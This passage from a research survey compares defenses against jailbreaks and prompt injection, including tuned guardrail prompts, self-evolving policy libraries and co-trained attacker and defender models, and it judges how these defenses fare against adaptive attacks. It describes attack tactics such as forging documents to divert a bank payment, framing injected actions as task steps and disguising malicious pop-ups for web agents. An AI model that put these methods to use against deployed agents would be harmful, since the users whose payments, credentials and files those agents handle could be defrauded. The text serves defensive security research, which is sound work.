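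These gains are real but incomplete, since the attacker still succeeded on 55% of requests. Huang and colleagues also report strong generalization to four unseen benchmarks, but there was little room for improvement. On one, the original filter already blocked 96% of the test prompts, and the final filter blocked 99%.

### FORK and the value of a handwritten baseline

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on protecting AI agents that use tools, such as one that can change a user's bank payments. A separate model, called a guardrail, approves or rejects each action before the agent takes it. A rejection comes with a message that helps the agent correct its plan but also helps an attacker decide what to try next.

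Suppose a landlord's notice raises the rent by €100 and an attacker has added a request to pay a different account. If the guardrail's message reveals that a new account must appear in two documents, the attacker can forge a second one. A message that the user asked only for a change in the amount is safer, because it lets the agent correct the payment without revealing anything the attacker can fake.

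FORK improves two collections of written rules in turns, one for the attacker and one for the guardrail. It keeps every earlier version of both. After measuring how often each attacker beats each guardrail, it enters the results in a table $M$ and trains the guardrail mainly against the mixture of attackers that solves

$$x^{*} \in \arg\max_x \min_y\, x^{\mathsf T} M y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of picking each attacker and each guardrail. This keeps old attacks in play, whereas an AEGIS defender tunes only against the latest winner. The precaution seems sensible, because no single attacker was the strongest against all the guardrails.

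The guardrail learned from 65 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks. Man and colleagues then tested it on 474 other scenarios, using a different model as the attacker. The attacker read every message and adapted its next move. The results below use one Qwen model as the agent and another as the guardrail.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
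| Handwritten rules, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Handwritten rules, free explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Tuned against an attacker that gains no new rules | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Tuned against only the latest attacker | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Tuning lowered attack success from 39.3% to 31.1% among the guardrails that explain their decisions, and a little over half of that drop depended on the attacker improving too. This agrees with the AEGIS result. However, each version comes from a single tuning run, so a difference of four or five points could partly be luck.

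The second row is more surprising, because handwritten rules with a fixed refusal were as secure as the tuned prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, attack success was also similar, at 22.8% for the handwritten rules and 22.1% for FORK. Man and colleagues report that FORK cuts attack success from 78.4% to 14.1% on average over three agents. In comparisons that separate the handwritten rules from co-optimization, nearly all of the drop comes from the rules. The guardrail using those rules also receives a protected copy of the user's original request. Tuning did make the guardrail more useful. With Sonnet, it raised the share of user tasks completed despite the attack from 64.0% to 86.1%.

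In the AEGIS study, the tuned prompt clearly beat a human-written baseline. But that baseline, originally written by the staff of a university course, is three or four sentences long. FORK's handwritten rules specify much more carefully who can authorize what. A stronger human baseline might shrink the AEGIS advantage as well.

Most of FORK's improvement also came early. On the tuning tasks, average attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% with the first guardrail update and to 32.7% with the second, then stopped falling. Man and colleagues deployed the second version instead of the fourth. The attacker still made small gains of 1.6 to 4.7 points against each new guardrail, but with 65 pairs of tasks, one pair accounts for about 1.5 points.

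Changes of this size are easy to overinterpret. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a similar contest over security flaws in code, in which attacker and defender add written skills to their own prompts. The attacker's success went up and down, but every value was within the range that an unchanging attacker would have produced by chance, so the pattern does not establish that the two sides were reacting to each other.

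### Defenses that revise a prompt for each request

All the defenses described so far stop changing before deployment, so attackers can still adapt their attacks afterward. Another group of methods lets the defense respond while it is in use.

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) writes a new defensive prompt for every request that a small classifier labels unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the chatbot. A guard model writes the prompt, which contains a summary of the request, a list of its risks and instructions on how to respond. The chatbot receives this text in place of the original request, and a scoring model rates its response for safety from 1 to 10. If the rating is too low, the guard model reads the failed attempt and writes a better prompt.

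This inner loop is a small language-feedback optimizer, but Li and colleagues also trained the guard model's weights. They collected pairs of better and worse defensive prompts from the loop and trained the model to favor the better ones. During deployment, the weights stay fixed and the model has no access to its earlier cases, so "co-evolving" describes the training more than the use.

The training attacks came from GCG and AutoDAN-Turbo, and the test added three other methods. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench with a single defensive prompt. The commercial models have no results for GCG and AutoDAN.

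| Chatbot | AutoDAN-Turbo (in training) | GCG (in training) | AutoDAN (new) | PAIR (new) | TAP (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 39.7% → 4.4% | 59.1% → 2.5% | 50.9% → 0.6% | 41.9% → 8.1% | 44.7% → 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0% → 0.9% | | | 13.1% → 2.2% | 15.6% → 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.4% → 8.4% | | | 30.6% → 6.3% | 29.1% → 10.3% |

The defensive prompt worked well in the test with new attacks, and the answers to ordinary questions hardly got worse. A second attempt at the prompt cut PAIR's success rate on Qwen-7B from 8.1% to 2.8%, and further attempts made little difference.

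It is less clear how much the tailored prompts add, because much of the protection comes from the classifier. The classifier missed 14.7% of the PAIR attacks on Qwen-7B. If the missed attacks succeeded about as often as PAIR attacks normally do, a system that refused every flagged request would have an attack success rate of around 6%, no worse than the 8.1% that EvoDefense reached with its first prompt. The tailored prompts do make refusals more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, Li and colleagues rate responses to harmful requests at 2.1 with the tailored prompts, compared with 1.0 for a rival guard model.

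The classifier's test may also have been easy, because the harmless questions in both its training data and the test came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary questions. An operator would want to know how the classifier handles harmless questions that resemble attacks.

Li and colleagues tested the defended chatbots adaptively by running AutoDAN-Turbo against them for up to 20 rounds per request. It succeeded on 5.6% to 11.3% of requests, compared with 30.5% to 45.3% without a defense. However, the guard model's training data included attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo. The search was also not especially strong, since it did worse against the undefended Qwen-7B than the ready-made attacks in the table (30.5% against 39.7%).

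### Defenses that learn across requests

In an iterative jailbreak, an attacker sends the same request many times with small changes. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defense that learns from these repeated attempts. A small model rewrites every request before the chatbot sees it, ideally turning a disguised request back into a plain one that the chatbot will refuse. When the chatbot refuses, the system treats the request as harmful and uses reinforcement learning, without written criticism, to update the small model's weights so that refusal of similar requests becomes more likely.

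A stream of near-identical attacks could push the small model too far in one direction and make it forget everything else. Kaneko and colleagues therefore damp repeated updates. They split each update $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ that points the same way as the running average of past updates and a part $g^{\perp}$ that is new, and apply

$$g' = \lambda\, g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

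If past updates all lie along the first axis, damping reduces an update of $(3, 4)$ to $(0.03, 4)$. Removing damping raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component did.

The attackers searched for jailbreaks with the defense in place. For each attack method, Kaneko and colleagues left that method out of the initial training. Averaging their results over the methods, with Llama Guard as the judge, gives:

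| Chatbot | No defense | Rewriting model, fixed | Rewriting model, updated in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Only the middle column shows results purely for new attacks. In the last column, the model keeps learning through thousands of test requests, so an attack method that is new at the beginning is familiar by the end. Operators want a defense that can catch up with an attacker this way, but the result doesn't show that the system was ready for the attack. Around 30% of attacks still succeed.

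The system learns only from refusals, so it gets better at blocking attacks that the chatbot already blocks and learns nothing directly from attacks that succeed. If the chatbot wrongly refuses an innocent request, the update makes that mistake more likely. In tests on ordinary questions, the harm was slight, and the chatbots' answers were still better than without rewriting.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses successful attacks to write defensive policies in plain language. After each task, a judge reads the full record. If the agent did something harmful, another model call turns the failure into a policy that lists the signs to look for and a response. The system files policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones, and adds the few most relevant to the system prompt for the next task.

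The library started empty, and the results include the early failures. Against two jailbreak methods that adapt to the defended model, attack success on DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 98% to 17.8% and from 50% to 7.8%. With the best fixed defenses, the rates were 79.7% and 35.2%. The gains were smaller on models that were already safer, such as Kimi K3, where the rates fell from 19.4% to 10.4% and from 28.1% to 10.5%.

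These numbers are among the best for any prompt-based defense against an adaptive attacker. They come from a setting where the defender also adapts and the attacker uses the same method on request after request. A defense that learns from failures has to fail first, and some failures, such as an unauthorized bank transfer, can't be undone.

A defense that learns from attacks also has to detect the ones that succeed. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) stores rules that describe an attack's form, such as a role-play inside a role-play, but not its topic, so that one rule can cover many requests. The system writes a rule only if its classifier had already labeled the request as some kind of attack. An attack that the classifier mistakes for a harmless request therefore produces no rule, even if the judge later finds that it succeeded.

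An attacker who can read the accumulated rules may find gaps in them. *CAITLYN* (2026) gave an attacker the text of four evolved defense skills and five tries at rewording each of 113 blocked attacks. Rewording could not work in 50 cases because the attack needed a particular string that the skills matched exactly. The attacker got past the skills in some of the other cases, and the system then updated them to close those gaps. Exact matching works when an attack has to name a certain file or command, but not when it can use any wording, as when a student asks for a higher mark.

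## Experiments that train the attacking and defending models themselves

Researchers can also train the weights of the attacking and defending models against each other. The results don't apply directly to defensive prompts, but they bear on whether such prompts generalize. The contest is broadly the same but much longer. AEGIS picks one winning injection in each of eight rounds, while a single training run can produce tens of thousands of attacks. Researchers who train weights have also measured how varied the attacks remain and how the defender copes with kinds of attack it never trained on, which prompt studies rarely measure.

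### Learning from successful attacks

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and its weights shift to make well-rewarded output more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes several attacks for the same forbidden request, and in the simplest case attack $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if a judge counts it as a success and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

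$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. A lone success gets 3.87, a much stronger push. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that request. Nothing in the formula rewards an attack for being different from the others.

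### Loss of attack variety

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained both the attacker and the defender with GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and found that the attacker became repetitive. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone, because a defender beats an untrained attacker too easily to learn much. The two models then take turns training for ten steps each. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it earns a reward for answering those helpfully, which discourages it from refusing everything.

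The defender was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (7B). The table shows how often attacks from four collections succeeded against it.

| Attack collection | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| DAN, jailbreaks that real users wrote | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |

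The larger attacker produced the better defender. That defender cut the success rate by at least three-quarters on the first three collections but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the poor result on DAN. In a separate run against an unchanging GPT-4.1, the attacker ended up wrapping almost every request in similar fiction. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame, a rival training method, reduced the DAN rate to 10.3%, but it differs from AdvGRPO in several ways.

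They also tried to restore variety to the attacks. A bonus for less predictable wording raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most of the new attacks were reworded versions of the old trick. A second technique had almost no effect. For the final defender, they picked a version from the point where the attacker stopped improving, because further training risked overfitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

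*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the loss of variety with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker was rewarded only for success.

After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden requests that were not in its training set. Another model converted the attacks into vectors, which lie close together when texts are similar. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates, attack diversity retention is

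$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

In the final check after round 12, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate kept rising. Its first attempt worked on at most 4% of requests before training, and by the end it worked on 85%, 58% and 77% of them against the original defender. The share of successful attacks presented as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, although in one run it ended at only 32%.

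Part of the decline comes from the measure, because the attacks got longer and longer attacks tend to lie closer together. Among attacks of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a clear decline.

Tava saw that ADR had fallen clearly below the study's threshold of 0.75 in every run and then decided, partly for budget reasons, to end training after round 12. Stopping when a fluctuating measurement is low tends to exaggerate a decline, and the confidence intervals don't account for this. But the measurements had been falling for many updates in all three runs, so the timing is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

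The study did not test whether the defenders generalized worse as a result. Tava had prepared held-out tests but left them unrun.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause by repeating the experiment with a fixed defender. The attacks narrowed sooner, with an ADR of 0.50 after 12 attacker updates, compared with 0.89 when the defender was also learning. After 24 updates, the ADR was 0.52 with the fixed defender and 0.55 with the learning one. A learning defender seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. The length of the delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 before the first defender update.

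The reward appears to have made the attacks more similar. From the first update, successful attacks resembled each other more than attacks in general did, so training the attacker to succeed also pushed it toward similar attacks. Late in the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of attacks opened with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still worked 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the most common opening, so the attacker was abandoning methods that worked. The defender's training data also became less varied, with hypothetical framing rising from 16% to 56% of the attacks in six rounds.

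### MAGIC and unseen attacks

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) tested the defender in *MAGIC* on unfamiliar attack methods. They first used worked examples to teach an attacker 20 ways of rewriting a harmful request, then alternated between training the attacker and training a separate defender. An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both roles, which Wen and colleagues argue causes conflicting updates to the same weights.

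The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests for five methods not used in training. GPT-4o judged the results, and a different model supplied the training rewards.

| Attack method | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

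This is a demanding test because the attack methods are new and search for jailbreaks against the trained defender. MAGIC improves on the original model throughout, but the best attack method still succeeds more than half the time. Multi-turn attacks with ten strategies per request do even better, succeeding on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9% against the original model.

Wen and colleagues also prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at the equilibrium of their game, which is a sequential game related to the minimax objective. This follows almost directly from the definition of the equilibrium, which requires the best possible reply to every prompt, and from the assumption that a safe refusal is always available. The success rates in the table show how far the trained defender is from this equilibrium.

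Training against an attacker that keeps learning did not make the defender safer on every measure. When the attacker was frozen, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while full MAGIC answered 94.5%. Some of the frozen version's apparent safety probably comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. In FORK, too, the clearest benefit of alternating attacker and defender updates was that the defense interfered less with the user.

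### GPT-Red

The largest experiment of this kind is OpenAI's. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It mainly writes prompt injections against AI agents. The training method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve against each other:

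1. The system picks a task, such as online research or coding, along with a defender and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker may edit one untrusted item that the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It can try out drafts on the defender and see what happens before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach.
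4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Both models' weights change accordingly.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model prompted to attack, the same frozen model allowed to test drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust to held-out injections. They plot the curves but don't state the size of the gap. The difference is in the same direction as in AEGIS, where a defender tuned against a static set of attacks generalized worse.

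In self-play against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders with different strengths helped keep the attacks varied, because no single attack beat them all and the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This is encouraging evidence for using many defenders, which Bullwinkel and colleagues had also proposed, but Wallace and colleagues judged variety mostly by inspection and gave no measure comparable to ADR.

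OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and tested the result in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, plus task collections and a whole field of work left out of training | Harder attacks or new tasks | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking live in the scenarios of a 2025 public contest | The scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
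| Attacks that people wrote for the same contest | The attackers | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |

These results are strong, especially since GPT-Red had beaten the human contestants in the same scenarios against an older model. But neither test used a new attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6, which would be a harder test. The live test was adaptive, but its attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had been trained on. The human attacks came from elsewhere, but they were fixed texts. GPT-5.6 also differs from its predecessors in much more than this training, so GPT-Red's share of the improvement is unknown.

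### Training a helper

Two other projects leave the chatbot's weights unchanged and train a separate model to protect it. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, which comes closest to prompt tuning. For each incoming request, a 3-billion-parameter model looks up the two most similar attacks in a memory of past attacks and writes a safety prefix, which the chatbot reads before the request.

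Zhang and colleagues tested EvoSafety on prompts from an unseen attack method, using only prompts that had broken the undefended chatbots. With EvoSafety's prefixes, 14.8% of these prompts still worked on a 4B chatbot, 17.9% on an 8B one and 21.7% on a 70B one. With a fixed, handwritten safety reminder, the rates were 29.1%, 41.4% and 22.2%, so the trained prefixes did much better than the reminder on the two smaller chatbots but barely better on the largest. Adding the new attacks to EvoSafety's memory, without further training, lowered its rates to 4.3%, 12.4% and 19.9%, but the attacks were then no longer unseen.

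In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns in text, by collecting, combining and revising written strategies, while a guard model that screens requests learns through its weights. The paper tested the guard on families of attack excluded from training. Their success rate fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200. It ended at 49% when the collection was fixed at 50, and at 38% when the collection grew without feedback from the current guard.

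On nine ordinary benchmarks, a guard trained against a fixed set of 100 strategies caught 90.3% of harmful prompts, one trained against a fixed set of 200 caught 92.5%, and full DARWIN caught 95.0%. More strategies and continued adaptation seem to have helped about equally. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training against a wider range of attacks produces a more general defense, although the larger set's attacks were also stronger.

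Qi and colleagues also disguised harmless requests with the attacker's tricks and trained the guard to let them through. Without these examples, the guard let through 59% of harmless requests on one difficult benchmark, down from 80%. The essay grader's staff could easily do something similar by tuning on honest essays that quote injections or discuss how to trick a grader.

### Prompt updates and weight updates

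Weights can hold far more information than a prompt. A 100-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 1,660 bits, roughly 200 bytes. Even the small add-on that Tava trained for each model contains millions of adjustable numbers. This extra capacity lets a model learn new abilities, while a prompt can only direct existing ones, but it also gives the model much more room to memorize old attacks. None of these studies tunes a prompt and trains weights against the same attacker, so which generalizes better is an open question. GEPA's prompts beat reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, so the greater capacity of weights doesn't imply that training them generalizes better.

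Prompts are much cheaper to update than model weights. The AEGIS team worked with 50 articles and a rented model. Each of Tava's original runs generated 36,864 training attacks, though it could run on a single data-center GPU, and few organizations could afford a run like OpenAI's. Prompts lose some of this advantage in deployment, because the chatbot has to process a long defensive prompt with every request, whereas new weights add nothing to the input. A separate guard or prefix writer adds a model call.

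An operator can read a tuned prompt and delete a bad rule, but nobody can read a rule off a set of weights. Readable text can still be hard to explain, as the tuned patch that asked for a thorough response shows. EvoSafety falls between tuned prompts and tuned weights because an operator can read its prefixes but not the policy that writes them.

Qi and colleagues point out that a defense trained into one model's weights can't be transferred to another model. A defensive prompt can be reused on another model but may not work there, as the AEGIS prompt's uneven results showed. A separate guard is easier to transfer because it judges the request without relying on the chatbot to follow its instructions. EvoSafety's prefixes rely on the chatbot to follow them, and their protection varied more between chatbots.

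### What carries over to prompts

The best-supported lesson is that a defender trained against a narrow range of attacks learns to resist only a narrow range. No single experiment demonstrates the whole causal chain. Tava measured the attacker's loss of variety but not the defender's generalization, and Qi and colleagues measured generalization but changed the attacker's strength along with its range. The reasoning applies to tuned prompts as well as trained weights, because in both cases a defender can learn only from the failures it is shown.

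Prompt-based attackers may lose variety in the same way, but this is still a conjecture. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the attacks, so a neglected strategy becomes less and less likely to appear. A prompt optimizer leaves that model unchanged, so the model could return to a neglected strategy in any round. But the optimizer also keeps whatever succeeds, and AEGIS passes only one winner per round to the defender. Nobody has tracked ADR over AEGIS's rounds.

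The remedy from GPT-Red might also carry over. An operator could tune the attack prompt against several detection prompts at once and apply GEPA's selection rule, which would keep any attack that is best against at least one of them. The defender would then face a mixed set of attacks in each round. This would be easy to try, but it could fail if all the detection prompts run on the same model and so miss the same attacks.

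## What happens when an attacker optimizes against the finished defense

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defenses were prompts. Three others retrained the model on known attacks, four added a filter, and two relied on a secret that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Every attack used the same basic loop of proposing an attack, scoring it, keeping the best attempts and updating the search. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

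- A gradient attack, GCG, used the target's weights to find effective tokens. They tried it only on Robust Prompt Optimization.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a model that had no safety training. For each target, the model had 32 sessions of five attempts and saw the response and a score after each attempt. It had also read the methods section of the paper on the defense.
- A search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, eight versions at a time, using written feedback and a critic model's scores. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
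- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission.

The search attack is a language-feedback optimizer, and Nasr and colleagues cite GEPA as one of its inspirations. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge is unlikely to explain the high success rates.

### Two handwritten prompts

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and encounters text that an outsider wrote to divert it. Each cell gives the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack, then that of the search attack.

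| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize the results as attack success rates as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with the search. The 1% is due more to the model than to the prompt, because MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, and the fixed attack rarely worked on it even without the defensive prompt.

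Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompts made the models no more robust. That fits three of the four models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That is about 22 fewer scenarios out of 80, too large a drop to attribute to chance. They expect that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They may be right, but they didn't test it. Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh searches would probably do more than one longer search.

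The human participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Success rates per submission are more informative than these totals, and neither prompt lowered them consistently. With Spotlighting, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Each comparison used a single scenario, and the participants varied greatly in skill, so I would not read much into the direction of any one change.

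People were still better attackers than the search. Both attempted 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### How far the result reaches

The third prompt, the suffix from Robust Prompt Optimization, failed on 98% of HarmBench requests under the reinforcement-learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack. Zhou and colleagues had measured a 0% attack success rate in their own adaptive test on Llama-2. Without a matching rate for an undefended model, we can't tell whether the suffix slows an attacker down.

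From these three cases, Nasr and colleagues conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but does not generalize. The evidence about tuned prompts in particular is thin, because an optimizer had tuned only one of the three. It used numerical gradients and produced a string of odd tokens. None of the 12 defenses was a prompt tuned through written criticism.

Such a prompt might do better because it can state in plain language who may authorize an action, like the rule GEPA found for saving memories. The two handwritten prompts were also in plain language but failed. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only stresses the user's task, and successful injections often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. A rule about authorization deals with this trick more directly.

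Nasr and colleagues also allow that co-optimization might help. They argue that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the current model throughout, and then only against that type of attack. Robust Prompt Optimization regenerated some of its attacks during tuning. DataSentinel, an injection detector trained with a minimax objective, in effect did the same, but the reinforcement-learning attack still bypassed it every time. Training against an attacker is evidently not enough if a later attacker is much stronger.

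### The nearest test of a prompt tuned by written criticism

AEGIS has not been tested against an adaptive attack. The best available evidence on a prompt tuned with language feedback comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who used GEPA to produce a memory passage. The passage completely stopped their adaptive attack on two models but mostly failed on Kimi-K2.6.

They also ran a second set of 200 cases, in which the false memory would change what an agent does, such as which files it sends. The passage held up better there:

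| Model | No defense, ordinary attack | Handwritten warning, adaptive attack | GEPA's passage, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 56.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 74.5% | 4.0% |

These results suggest that tuned prompts can generalize. On GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the adaptive attack worked more than half the time against a sensible handwritten warning but rarely against the tuned passage.

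But the attack was much weaker than the search by Nasr and colleagues. It used the same text for every document and all six models. Pulipaka and colleagues refined that text against a stand-in, GLM-4.7-Flash, and never ran the search on the models in the table. They also leave unclear whether the stand-in had GEPA's passage in its prompt or only the handwritten warning. The zeros are therefore a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. No published study appears to have tested a prompt tuned by written criticism against a stronger search that queries the protected model itself and writes a new attack for each case.

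Two related experiments suggest what such a search might find. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching the web. It turned a first round of attack strategies into written advice for the agent, froze the advice, and let the attacker evolve for three more rounds. The attacker kept getting stronger. Against defenders from all three rounds, the third-round attacker also lowered the agent's accuracy more than the first-round attacker did.

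The other, *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), tests a model that reports the verdict of a logic program to a user. A hardened system prompt, which told the model to trust the program's verdict over any notes in the input, cut the success rate of injections from 61% to 14%. A single attack written with that prompt in mind, without any search, raised the rate to 43%. Another attack, also written with the prompt in mind, only claimed more authority and reached 22%.

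### Web agents and ten rounds of feedback

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice. Its button leads to a harmful download, a fake login form or a request for permissions, and the screen does not show the button's address.

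A language model rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds. It had a description of how the defense works, including the text of any defensive prompt, and received the agent's response after each round. Zhang and colleagues then tested the chosen page in three new runs, using two kinds of agent, both based on Qwen3-VL-8B. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and text fields. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the harmful action, before and after the rewriting.

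| Defensive prompt | Agent with page elements | Screenshot-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 89.4% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 99.1% |
| Warning about pop-ups | 91.9% → 94.8% | 98.7% → 99.3% |
| Warning from WASP | 93.7% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 98.7% |
| Four worked examples of caution | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

Across all the defenses, including filters, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents. But most of the defensive prompts gave no protection against the original pop-ups either, so their results show little about whether adapting the attacks helped.

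The four worked examples on the screenshot-only agent are the one informative case, and their protection weakened gradually as the attacks changed. On an older set of download pop-ups that openly stated their purpose, the examples cut the attack success rate from 82.7% to 0%, though partly by luck, since the agent sometimes clicked inside the pop-up and missed the button. On the new, innocent-looking pop-ups the rate was 36.9%, and it rose to 69.8% after at most ten rounds of optimization against the defense. The adapted attacks worked on 46.7% of login pages and about 81% of the others. Refusing to enter a password is one of the behaviors the examples demonstrate, so the defense seems to be mostly a patch for the specific cases it covers.

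Zhang and colleagues also tested the attacks on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with no further search. They kept only pages that had beaten the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the model and type of agent, and stayed above 80% under every defense. When the agents had the four worked examples as a defense, pages adapted to those examples beat the screenshot-only Gemma agent 92.0% of the time and the Muse agent 82.7% of the time. With no defense, the same pages succeeded 99.2% and 97.7% of the time. The examples still helped a little, but an attacker could do most of the optimization on another model.

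It is less clear how much the rewriting contributed to this transfer. The other two agents may click on most pop-ups, rewritten or not, and testing them on the original pop-ups would show whether they do.

The defender can also adapt after seeing the attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their original attack pages, and its failure rate against those pages fell from around 90% to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1%. Zhang and colleagues did not attack it again.

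### "Adaptive" covers a wide range

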